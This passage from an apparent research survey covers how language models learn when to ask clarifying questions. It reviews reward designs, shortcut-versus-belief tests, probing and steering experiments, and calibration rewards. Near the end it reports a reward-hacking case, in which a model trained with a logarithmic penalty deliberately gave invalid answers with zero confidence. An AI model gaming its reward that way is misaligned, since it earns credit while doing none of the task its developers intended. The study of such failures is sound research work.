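If outcome reward is a weak signal, developers can reward good questions directly. Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data*, found that rewarding good questions led to more successful outcomes than rewarding the outcomes themselves. In their experiments, one model asks a user about a vague database request, such as "list the top earners", which doesn't say how many people to list or what counts as earnings. Another model then writes the query.

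The researchers trained the asking model, Qwen3-8B, in two ways. Under outcome reward, it scored 1 if the final query was right and 0 otherwise. Under the question reward, it scored well for covering the ambiguities that annotators had listed without wasting questions. They then tested both versions on six collections of requests, with the same model writing the queries:

| Training of the asking model | Ambiguities covered | Correct queries |
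| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.4% | 50.4% |
| Outcome reward | about 71% | about 52% |
| Question reward | 77.4% | 54.6% |

Outcome reward helped a little, but it depends on the query as well as the questions, so a model that asks the right question and then writes a faulty query gets no credit for the question. In another outcome-reward run, on a harder collection, the share of ambiguities covered fell from 66.8% to 59.4%, and the run later crashed. Few groups of 16 attempts in that run contained both right and wrong queries, so GRPO had few differences in reward to learn from.

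Ghoroghchian and colleagues caution that they trained each version only once and for different lengths of time, with 40 updates for the question-reward model and 16 and 40 for the two outcome-reward models. But the outcome-reward model with 40 updates did hardly better than the one with 16, so the length of training probably doesn't explain the gap. A more important limitation is that the decision to ask was not left entirely to the model, because clear requests skipped the questioning stage in the tests. The results therefore cover what the model asks about vague requests and when it stops, but not whether it can tell which requests are vague.

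Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to help users with bookings, using a reward that did not include task success. The model was rewarded for laying out its reasoning and question in the required format and for the quality of the question, as rated by another language model. Its success rate rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shrank from 8.1 turns to 5.8, so good questions evidently help with such tasks. But the model could earn the full reward only by asking, and Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that nothing penalized needless questions. Reinforcement learning was also not essential, since DPO on pairs of conversations with and without clarification achieved 45.7%.

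Ratings of question quality can also be misleading. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to decide when a customer-service assistant should ask the customer something. Its reward was the rise in the probability it gave to the customer's true goal after the reply, and not asking scored 0. Like AssistanceZero, this method uses the true goal during training to assess the model's belief. The researchers compared it with a reward based on ratings of question quality:

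| Model that decides when to ask | Success on retail tasks | Success on airline tasks | Average number of interventions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on question ratings | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The model trained on information gain and the model trained on ratings did equally well on retail tasks, the only kind used in training. On airline tasks, the model trained on ratings did worse than asking no questions. The differences amount to only a few of the 50 airline tasks, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Still, the model trained on information gain intervened less than half as often as the one trained on ratings.

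These methods differ in which model measures the gain. Li and colleagues found that using the model still in training, instead of a frozen copy, cut the share of ambiguous requests it asked about from 87% to 23%. They suggest that the reward drifts as the model changes. Deng and colleagues used the model in training and still improved its questions, so a frozen copy doesn't always seem necessary.

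*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines outcome reward with another measure of information. According to Li and colleagues, it rewards a question based on how much the user's reply changes the probabilities of the agent's next actions. This is close to measuring the value of information, though a different action is not necessarily a better one. The training method introduced with the AskBench benchmark (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) instead uses written scoring criteria, called rubrics. Li and colleagues object that each task needs its own rubric, which makes the method hard to apply at scale.

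### Where outcome reward was enough

Outcome reward alone has sometimes been enough to learn a good policy. Mikulik and colleagues' bandit agents learned almost perfect policies from reward by policy gradient, as did Chan's network in some of his toy environments. Woodward's assistants learned to ask without any reward for asking. In the reference game, Khebour and Krishnaswamy also tried their chooser with a weaker imitation model, which scored 0.908 on its own. Training on the game's score raised this to 0.945, slightly higher than any system in their main comparison.

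In all of these successes, the agents tried the informative action often enough to learn its value. A bandit agent has only two machines to choose from. Woodward's agents sometimes acted at random during training, and the chooser deliberately sampled both questions and answers. The set of possible goals was also small, or a program kept track of it.

No language-model experiment described here shows ordinary policy-gradient training with outcome reward alone turning a model that rarely asks into one that asks nearly whenever it should. Li and colleagues' outcome-only version came closest to testing this, and it fell far short of that result. Wu and colleagues' CollabLLM doesn't provide such evidence, because its reward included a bonus for interactivity.

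### Model size and length of training

These language models are all small, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Larger ones may be better at using replies, which would make their early questions more rewarding. Li and colleagues found some evidence for this with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. When they removed the information-gain reward but kept the ambiguity labels, the smaller model continued to ask, but its answers after a question were almost all wrong. The larger model's score after a question fell only from 76.8 to 70.0. In the earlier calculation, this means the larger model had a higher u without the information-gain reward.

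Models of similar size can learn quite different asking habits from the same reward. With the full reward, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model asked questions about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained the same way asked about 81% and 3%.

Training was also short by commercial standards. Li and colleagues' main run took 22 hours on eight graphics processors, or 176 processor-hours, a tiny fraction of the processor time used for reinforcement learning on the much larger DeepSeek R1. Failure after 300 updates is weak evidence that far longer training would also fail.

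Longer training helped the chooser in the reference game. After shortened training, one run was still swinging between asking about none of the ambiguous requests and most of them, whereas all five full-length runs ended with nearly identical behaviour. But the GRPO run that stopped asking second questions did so late in training, and PPO in Minecraft converged on doing almost nothing. Once a model has stopped asking, more training of the same kind is unlikely to make it start again. Developers can reduce this risk by first training the model to imitate people who ask, although imitation can also teach a shortcut.

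## How to tell uncertainty-driven asking from a habit

A model that has learned a shortcut may ask as often as one that tracks what the user wants, and its questions may be just as useful. To tell them apart, researchers need situations in which the two would behave differently. Finding such situations requires separating four things that people often call "ambiguity": whether the user's words have several meanings, whether the model is unsure what this user wants, whether it is unsure of the facts, and whether an answer would be worth having.

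### Four things called ambiguity

Zhang and Choi (2023) point out in *Clarify When Necessary* that "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but typically doesn't. The sentence is ambiguous, but a model that has learned how people talk has little uncertainty about which Boston the speaker means.

Suppose someone writes, "Book me a hotel room in Lisbon for Friday." The wording is unambiguous, but the assistant is unsure whether she would rather save money or stay near the station. Only one hotel has a room left, so her answer wouldn't change which hotel the assistant books.

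A model can also understand a question and not know the answer, such as who was mayor of a small town in 1931. Asking the user won't help, because she is the one who wants to know. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, therefore want models to ask when they are unsure what a question means and to decline to answer when they are unsure of the facts. They gave six models real search questions, more than half of them ambiguous, and then spelled out the intended meanings. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59.1% to 68.7%, but Qwen3-8B's only from 33.1% to 33.7%. Clarification helps little if the model doesn't know the answer under any reading, and Baan and colleagues attribute such small gains to this lack of factual knowledge.

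An answer can also be valuable when the model has no doubts. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a dispatcher asks an assistant to plan the morning's rides. The records list an 11:40 return deadline for vehicle 1, but only the dispatcher knows that today's deadline is 10:00. An assistant that trusts the records sees no value in asking, even though the question would be very valuable to the dispatcher because the plan may fail without it. If the assistant's prior allowed for out-of-date records, its estimate of the question's value would be closer to the value for the dispatcher.

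The same doubt can justify a question in one setting and not in another. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) object to fixed confidence thresholds because being 80% sure may be enough in a casual game but far from enough in a medical diagnosis.

### Why a label can't stand in for a belief

An ambiguity label describes only a question's wording, so it doesn't show whether a particular model has more than one answer to choose between. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The question is labelled ambiguous whichever films a model knows. A model that knows both has two answers to choose between, but one that knows only the 2016 film has a single answer, and nothing it knows makes the question ambiguous.

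One study distinguishes a question's world ambiguity, the number of correct answers it has, from its model ambiguity, the number of those answers a particular model can give. To measure model ambiguity, the researchers asked each model every spelled-out version of a question ten times and counted an answer as available if the model gave it at least nine times. Larger models tended to have more answers available, though even the strongest fell well short of the full number. A model should decline to answer if it has no answer available, answer if it has one, and ask if it has two or more.

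Most existing methods of detecting ambiguity did little better than chance at predicting whether a model had two or more answers available, although they do well when judged against labels of which questions are ambiguous. Training on such labels has the same weakness. If a question about a snake could refer to more than one film, a model that knows only one of them is still rewarded for asking which is meant, even though it has no doubt to resolve.

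Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, had already tried using a model's own uncertainty to build training examples. They had the model rewrite each question more precisely and measured how much its uncertainty fell. A large fall suggested that the model had enough knowledge to detect an ambiguity in the question. They trained Mistral 7B on 1,382 examples built this way and, for comparison, on the full set of 10,036 labelled examples. On unfamiliar questions whose answers depend on the date, the F1 score for handling ambiguous questions was 44.0 with the smaller set and 33.7 with the full set. On questions whose answers depend on place, the scores were about equal.

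Model ambiguity also differs from a belief about the user because it counts answers without weighing how likely each one is. A model that knows both films has a count of two even if it is 99% sure which one the user means. The count also leaves out readings that the model recognizes but can't answer, as Tang, Tomov and colleagues acknowledge. A model that could look up the cast would have good reason to ask about those readings.

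### Two policies with the same score

The reference game described earlier, in which an assistant has to name the item a shopper has in mind, shows the problem with shortcuts precisely. The right item scores +1, a wrong one −1, and each question subtracts 0.1. Suppose half the training episodes leave two equally likely items and the other half leave one. Suppose also that the shopper always says "that jacket" when two items remain and "the jacket" when one does.

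A phrase policy asks when it sees "that jacket". A candidate policy asks when two items remain. Both ask in the same half of the episodes, so both earn

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95

The two behave identically in every training episode, so the reward can't favour either, however long training lasts. Fresh test episodes of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference either. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents this problem in fields from medical imaging to language processing. One training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use.

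Now suppose that real shoppers say "that jacket" half the time, however many items remain. The four combinations are equally common:

| Situation | Phrase policy | Candidate policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "That jacket", two items | asks, 0.9 | asks, 0.9 |
| "That jacket", one item | asks, 0.9 | answers, 1 |
| "The jacket", two items | guesses, 0 | asks, 0.9 |
| "The jacket", one item | answers, 1 | answers, 1 |
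| Average | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The phrase policy now does worse than asking every time, which would earn 0.9. Nearly all of its loss comes from the third row, where it fails to ask.

A few exceptions in the training data would barely break the tie. If the phrase and the number of items disagree in one episode in a hundred, equally often in each direction, the phrase policy's average reward falls by 0.005. Noise in the sampled rewards could easily hide a difference that small during training.

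Counting items is itself a stand-in for a belief, and it works here only because the items are equally likely. If the model is 97% sure which of two jackets the shopper means, guessing scores 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, which beats asking. In general, if the likelier item has probability p and a question costs c, the assistant should ask only when

c < 2(1 − p)

The candidate policy would ask anyway.

### Changes that separate them

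Start from a case in which both policies ask, with the phrase present and two equally likely items, and change one thing at a time:

| Change | Score for asking | Score for acting at once | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.9 | 0 | Ask |
| A question costs 1.2 | −0.2 | 0 | Act |
| The shopper has already given the deciding detail | 0.9 | 1 | Act |
| Either item would suit her | 0.9 | 1 | Act |
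| She can't answer | −0.1 | 0 | Act |
| She can correct a wrong choice at a cost of 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Act |
| The model knows of only one of the items | 0.9 by its own belief | 1 by its own belief | Act |

Uncertainty-driven asking follows the last column. If the phrase sets off the question, the model asks in every row.

These changes all reduce the reason to ask, so a model that stops asking whenever anything looks unusual would pass too. Researchers also need changes that increase the reason to ask, such as leaving out the phrase while two items remain, or teaching the model about a second item. Each change also needs a control. For example, if a detail about the jacket's colour removes the need to ask, an equally long remark about the weather shouldn't stop the model from asking.

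*Cost.* The new cost of asking has to cross the threshold above which asking is no longer worthwhile. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 shouldn't affect a question about two equally likely items, where the threshold is 1, but it should stop questions when the model is 80% sure, where the threshold is 0.4. Great apes have passed a similar test. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews experiments in which apes could bend down and look into tubes before choosing the one that held food. When looking took more effort, apes looked much less often if they already knew where the food was, but kept looking if they didn't. A habit of always checking before choosing would not produce that pattern.

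Human behavior is a looser standard than the formula. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, had 120 people rate how likely they would be to ask before following an instruction, such as getting a pot from one of several cabinets. Going from one possible cabinet to two raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, but going from two to three made no difference. Making a mistake more serious, for example when the instruction was to break down a door with a sledgehammer, added about 4.5 points. A language model might therefore still be asking as people do if it asks more when there are two possibilities instead of one, no more when there are three, and only slightly more when the stakes are higher.

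Varying an earlier detail is the most direct test of whether the model updates a belief, because the wording of the request stays exactly the same. The detail should appear in different forms and places, so that the model can't rely on having seen a particular sentence in training.

*The same action either way.* Tang, Fan and colleagues build this test into their planning tasks. They measure what a missing fact is worth by the loss that even the safest plan risks without it:

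Δ = minₓ max( loss of plan x if the fact is false, loss of plan x if it is true )

The loss runs from 0 for the best plan to 1 for a plan that can't be carried out. If the same plan is best whatever the answer, Δ is 0. Facts that matter are paired with "twins" that sound just as important but don't affect which plan is best. For example, the best plan depends on vehicle 1's new return time but not on vehicle 2's. An assistant that asked only to reduce its uncertainty would ask about both.

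The value of a fact can also depend on what else the assistant knows. Vehicle 1's return time has a Δ of 0.353 for an assistant that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows every other hidden fact. For a 25-minute limit on rides, Δ rises from 0 to 0.141 between the same two assistants. If a researcher labelled each question useful or useless in advance, the label for either of these facts would be wrong for one of the assistants.

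One test uses a user who can't answer. The model must have this information before it asks, for example from a note that the shopper is choosing a present and has no further information. Baan and colleagues' simulated user replies "I don't know" to questions that are off topic or that it can't answer, which also makes it possible to test whether the model then repeats the question.

A model that treats every guess as final will ask too often when the user can easily correct mistakes. The assistant built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, by contrast, allows for corrections.

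Researchers could change what a model knows while keeping the question the same, by asking about the snake before and after teaching the model about the second film. A change in how often the model asks for clarification then couldn't come from the question's wording. Putting the new information in the prompt is easier but riskier, because *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) reports that retrieved text makes models less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question is ambiguous.

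Failing one of these tests doesn't necessarily mean a model has no belief. If every question in training carried a penalty of 0.1, a model could track probabilities perfectly and still have learned the 95% threshold as a fixed rule. It would fail the test that changes the penalty but pass the one with the earlier detail.

Another approach checks, without changing the situation, whether a model asks more when its own confidence is low. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, measure confidence by how often five sampled answers agree, and *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) uses probabilities that the model states when prompted. But the wording of a hard request often shows that it is hard, and that wording could cause both the low confidence and the question. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited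 Metacognition in LLMs*, studied a related choice, whether to answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and controlled for topic, length and other signs of difficulty. Both the model's own confidence and these surface cues influenced the choice. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) sets a stricter standard, that a model's reports should predict its own probabilities better than a nearly identical model would. Applied to asking, this standard would require a model's questions to track its own uncertainty more closely than that of a nearly identical model.

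### If a model passes every test

A natural objection is that a model that passes all of these tests tracks uncertainty in the only sense that matters, and that there is no point in looking for a "real" belief behind its behaviour. The theory gives this objection some support. An agent trained to the optimum acts as if it held beliefs about the hidden goal, but Grau-Moya and colleagues note that it doesn't in general have to compute them. A user whose files are safe also has no obvious reason to care how the assistant decided to ask.

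Uncertainty-driven asking also doesn't require the model to be aware of its uncertainty. Subias and colleagues describe a long dispute over whether animals that decline difficult trials know that they are uncertain or are merely uncertain. Being uncertain is enough for an assistance game, as long as the uncertainty changes with the evidence and guides the decision to ask.

The objection would succeed if the model behaved correctly under every possible condition, but nobody can test them all. The six changes in the table can each be present or absent, which makes 64 combinations, and testing the changes one at a time covers only seven. A model could pass those seven by learning a list of exceptions, such as to ask when it sees "that jacket" unless the detail came earlier or the shopper can't answer. The list would have no exception for a new condition, such as an order history that shows which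 jacket she means. A model that asks because it is uncertain would need no new rule, because the history would change its belief about which jacket she means.

More tests of the same kind help only a little. If a model makes no mistakes on 100 randomly chosen requests, its true error rate on requests of that kind is probably below 3%, but this gives no guarantee about other kinds. Keeping some of the changes out of training and then testing the model on them is more informative. Evidence about what the network computes can also help, because it gives a reason to expect one kind of behaviour rather than another in untested cases.

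### Between a habit and a belief

Few trained models are likely to fit either description perfectly. Training on ambiguity labels could plausibly produce a good ambiguity detector, which reads the whole conversation and recognizes when a request still has several meanings, even in subjects it never saw in training. Such a detector wouldn't ask about "that jacket" when only one item is left, and it would stop asking once the shopper had supplied the missing detail. For everyday requests, it might be all that users need. Asking about an ambiguous request is often worthwhile, but the detector would still ask when it isn't, such as when both readings lead to the same action, when the shopper can't answer, or when a question would inconvenience the shopper more than a mistake would.

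*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case study in which the mechanism for recognizing whether a model knew of a person or thing seemed to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieved facts about it. A similar mechanism for recognizing whether the model knows what a user wants could make its questions depend on its own state, but still fail when a familiar-looking request has an unusual goal.

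Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, propose a way to measure such mixtures in a related problem, predicting whether a model will answer a question wrongly. They estimate how well a predictor could do from the question alone, for instance by learning that the model is weak in history, and subtract this from its total score. The remainder is the contribution of the model's own state. They found that predictors that rely on the question tend to fail on unfamiliar data. The same subtraction would work for clarifying questions, though relying on a cue in the wording is not always a mistake. "That jacket" may be evidence that there are several jackets the user could mean, and a well-behaved assistant would take it into account but let stronger evidence override it.

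A model that asks partly because of a cue and partly because of its beliefs can be hard to notice from rewards. In the shopping example, a model that asks whenever it sees the phrase or two items remain earns 0.925 if the phrase appears independently of how many items remain, against 0.95 for the candidate policy. It asks every necessary question, but also asks an unnecessary one in a quarter of episodes.

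A network may compute a good measure of its uncertainty and still not use it. Grau-Moya and colleagues warn of this in describing their method for making agents cautious in unfamiliar situations, which uses disagreement among other networks as the measure of uncertainty. If the agent also sees the situation directly, training may lead it to ignore the disagreement, which would then be no help in a truly new situation. The same could happen in a language model, because it always sees the full text of a request alongside whatever belief it has formed.

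## Whether language models hold the relevant uncertainty and act on it

Many language models will call a question ambiguous if a researcher asks them to judge it, then answer the same question without comment when a user asks it. They may be uncertain about what the user wants but fail to act on that uncertainty, or they may recognize vague wording without having any belief about the user.

### Recognizing ambiguity without asking

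In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) found an early form of this gap in versions of GPT-3. They removed details from trivia questions, turning "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" into "Where in England was she born?" Given a few labelled examples, the models could tell vague questions from precise ones, but they rarely asked for the missing detail unprompted. Kuhn and colleagues suspected that the training data contained few dialogues with clarifying questions.

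*Knowing but Not Showing* measured recognition and asking in ten later models. Su and Cardie took 1,000 real search questions, 575 of them labelled ambiguous. They told each model to answer the questions and, separately, to judge whether each one was ambiguous. Another model then picked out the replies that contained a clarifying question. These are the results for six of the ten:

| Model | Judged ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous: clear questions | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
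| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The models hardly ever asked, but they also recognized ambiguity less well than the paper's title suggests. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished the two kinds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguished them best, but the gap between its two rates was only 24 percentage points. The models may also have asked so rarely partly because they were instructed to answer directly.

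With relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately and asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking about ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie think the passages act mainly as a cue that a question is answerable, because most models also judged fewer questions ambiguous when they had the passages. That can't fully explain GPT-4o's behavior. With the passages, it judged 62% of ambiguous questions and 36% of clear ones to be ambiguous, a slight improvement, but it stopped asking for clarification altogether.

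How often models ask also depends heavily on the set-up. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 173 ambiguous questions about company accounts, such as "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" The answer is $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its apps division. The models could search, put a yes-or-no question to a simulated user, or answer. GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini asked the user in 96–99% of cases. On questions from the collection that Su and Cardie used, GPT-4o asked only 2.5% of the time when allowed to, and GPT-5-mini less than 1%. The two tests differ in subject as well as format, so it is unclear which made the difference. Since every financial question was ambiguous, the high rates don't show that the models would ask less often when a question was clear.

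Asking questions helped the models little. GPT-5 gave the intended answer 20.2% of the time, GPT-4o 4.6% and GPT-5-mini never, although all three were right more than 90% of the time when the researchers supplied the missing detail. Most of GPT-4o's errors were replies such as "please specify the exact period", given after the user had already responded. Even when the user could reply freely, which conveys information faster than yes-or-no answers, GPT-5-mini got none of 50 questions right.

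### Looking inside the network

What a model writes is only indirect evidence of what it computes. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from these numbers while leaving the model itself unchanged. For ambiguity, it calculates

Pr(ambiguous) = σ(w · h + b)

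where h is the list of activations, w gives each of them a weight, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe works on questions it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of question in a simple form.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained such probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes classified 91–97% of new questions correctly. Probes that used a single neuron (one number in the list) did nearly as well in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and probes that used three did nearly as well in Llama 3.1 8B.

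However, the clear questions were more detailed versions of the ambiguous ones. For example, the clear version of "Who was the president in 1989?" adds "in Russia". A probe could therefore do well by detecting longer or more specific questions. This is a particular concern because the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in a question. If a neuron has a very large value at the first token and small values elsewhere, its average falls as the question gets longer, so a probe could use it to measure length. The probes also did well within the first five layers, as one would expect if they were detecting a simple property of the text. Probes restricted to the few selected neurons correctly classified about 90% or more of 1,000 mostly clear trivia questions, but trivia questions tend to be detailed too. Ambiguous and clear questions of equal length would make a better test.

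A probe of this kind is trained on ambiguity labels, so even a perfect one would not detect a belief about the user. The question "Who was the president in 1989?" is labeled ambiguous even if the conversation has been about Moscow. To find a belief, researchers would have to test whether a probe could recover probabilities that change with the earlier conversation.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the activations to see whether the model's behaviour would follow, a method called steering. They added a multiple of a chosen direction v to the activations:

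h′ = h + α · v

They calculated v by comparing ambiguous questions that the model had declined to answer or had asked about with clear questions. They then steered each model on 500 ambiguous questions that it had previously answered directly. The table gives the share that it no longer answered directly:

| Model | Changing one to three neurons | Changing all neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% | 62.8% |
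| Mistral 7B | 18.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.2% | 53.6% |

Reversing the direction in the few selected neurons made the models answer 18–56% of the questions they had declined or asked about, so these activations can affect whether a model answers. But the researchers counted refusals together with clarifying questions, and they built the direction v partly from cases where the model hadn't answered. It may therefore represent not answering rather than ambiguity. Steering also shows only that a researcher can connect such a signal to behaviour, not that the model normally does so.

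Wang and colleagues compared the activations of four Qwen models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, on financial questions with and without an added detail that settles each question's meaning. The activations differed most in the last few layers, whereas Zhang and colleagues' signal was already strong in the first few, so the two methods may be measuring different things. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the longer text could also explain the difference in activations.

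On the two larger models, they trained another probe to tell whether a question's ambiguity was about the part of a company or the accounting measure. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common type. They caution that this shows only that the information is available in the network, not that the model uses it, and that they still need to check how well the words alone predict the type of ambiguity.

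Two further results suggest that what a probe can decode from a model is a weak predictor of what the model will ask about. First, training a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate conversations with well-aimed questions raised its rate of asking from 55% to 100%, and the share of cases in which it asked about the right kind of ambiguity from 25% to 69%, but probes could decode the kind of ambiguity no better than before. Second, none of the tested models asked about the kind that was easiest to decode, which was how a company decides when to count revenue. The benchmark has only nine such questions, so this result is tentative.

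### Comparing a stated belief with the decision to ask

The puzzle task in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* comes closer to the belief in an assistance game. A person can see a target pattern and tells a model which piece to place, while the model sees 24 pieces, many of them alike. The hidden goal is the piece the person has in mind. In a separate request that doesn't affect its move, the model gives a probability for each piece. The researchers summarized these probabilities by their entropy:

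H = −Σ p · ln p

This is 0 if the model is certain, 0.69 if two pieces are equally likely and 3.18 if all 24 are.

| Model | Asked, with pictures of the pieces | Asked, with text descriptions | Average entropy when it placed a piece | Average entropy when it didn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% | 1.58 | 1.87 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% | 0.72 | 1.16 |

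The entropy figures are for picture inputs. All three models were more uncertain on turns when they held back, as they must be if uncertainty drives their questions, although some of those turns contained no question. GPT-5's questions were also fairly well targeted when it saw pictures. It asked on 22% of the turns where the model in the original recordings had placed a wrong piece, and on 11% of the turns where that model had placed the right one. When GPT-5 was given text descriptions, there was no clear difference between the two rates.

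But the stated belief predicted mistakes poorly. In a random pair of one wrong and one right placement, the wrong one had the higher entropy only 55–67% of the time, depending on the model and format, where chance would be 50%. A model that asked whenever entropy was above its median would have asked about 57–68% of the wrong placements, but also, needlessly, about 41–48% of the right ones.

One reason is that the stated belief changed much more with the vagueness of the instruction than with the number of pieces that fitted it. The researchers made instructions vaguer in four steps, from a full description with the piece's number to "Place the next piece." Each step added about 0.3 to the entropy of GPT-4.1's stated belief and about 0.5 to that of the newer models. They then kept the instruction the same and changed the pieces. If "place the spiral piece" fits one piece, entropy should be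 0, and if it fits six equally well, it should be 1.79. Adding five look-alikes to a set with only one matching piece raised the models' entropy by only about 0.1 with pictures and 0.2–0.4 with text. Their accuracy fell sharply, yet with one small exception they were no more likely to hold back. Often the model's top choice changed from the right piece to a look-alike, and its confidence stayed almost as high.

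In an experiment with 210 people, there was no sign that warnings based on such a weak signal helped people tell right moves from wrong ones. Participants saw recorded moves with a description of the piece and decided whether to accept them. When the researchers added warnings of uncertainty only to wrong moves, acceptance of wrong moves fell from 57% to 36%. When the model's entropy determined which moves got warnings, acceptance fell from 57% to 50% for wrong moves and from 79% to 60% for right ones. With about 42 people in each group, these last two changes could be due to chance.

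### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

A model is well calibrated if answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Outcome reward gives a model no incentive to express its uncertainty. Suppose 60% of users mean one thing by a request and 40% another, and the model picks the likelier meaning with probability r. Its average reward is

0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.2r

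This is highest at r = 1, so training pushes the model towards always giving the same answer. Ten sampled answers would then agree, and the model's token probabilities would be close to 1, although four users in ten want something else. The uncertainty might still exist elsewhere in the network, but these two common measures would miss it.

GPT-4.1's behaviour in the puzzle fits this account. Its token probabilities for the pieces it placed averaged 0.97, but only 53% of those placements were right. The probabilities it stated for the same pieces averaged 0.55. The two measures separated right placements from wrong ones about equally well, so the token probabilities carried some information about errors, though they were badly miscalibrated. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the miscalibration. To show that, researchers would need to test the same model before and after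 such training.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also discusses earlier work that points to a problem with how models express uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues (2024) argued that RLHF can encourage overconfident answers by penalizing expressions of doubt, while Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the confidence RLHF-trained models state can be better calibrated than their token probabilities. Su and Cardie suggest that rewards that penalize doubt also train models not to mention ambiguity they have detected, though their experiments don't test this.

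Developers can reward honest confidence directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a confidence q with each answer and uses the reward

R = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 by saying 70% and 0.40 by claiming certainty. Being right more often also earns more, so the model has no reason to give bad answers just because their quality is easy to predict.

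A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but it has no upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model can therefore get a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. That earns 0, whereas an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success earns 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average. In a toy task in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty nearly always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. The model trained with the Brier penalty was right 34.4% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by about two percentage points on average. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness, and uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

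These rewards can make a model's stated confidence more accurate, but they don't train it to recognize when to ask. Even if developers scored answers against a hidden goal, a single confidence number would combine doubt about the goal, which the model can resolve by asking, with doubt about the facts.

### Putting the belief in front of the model

Baan and colleagues tried to connect uncertainty to asking without further training. By default, their six models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only about 3% of questions. Baan and colleagues therefore sampled ten answers from each model and put them back into its prompt. They instructed the model to answer if the samples agreed, ask for clarification if the samples reflected different readings of the question, and decline if the samples only contradicted each other on the facts. For comparison, they had the models choose a strategy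 without seeing the samples.

The table groups questions by what the model chose to do and shows how often its ordinary direct answers were right in each group. The figures with samples are averages over three versions of the prompt.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy where it chose to answer | Where it chose to ask | Where it chose to decline | Share of questions it asked about that were labelled ambiguous |
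| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, instructions only | 45.2% | 18.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, with its samples | 68.5% | 16.5% | 12.2% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructions only | 63.1% | 37.5% | 27.3% | 76.7% |
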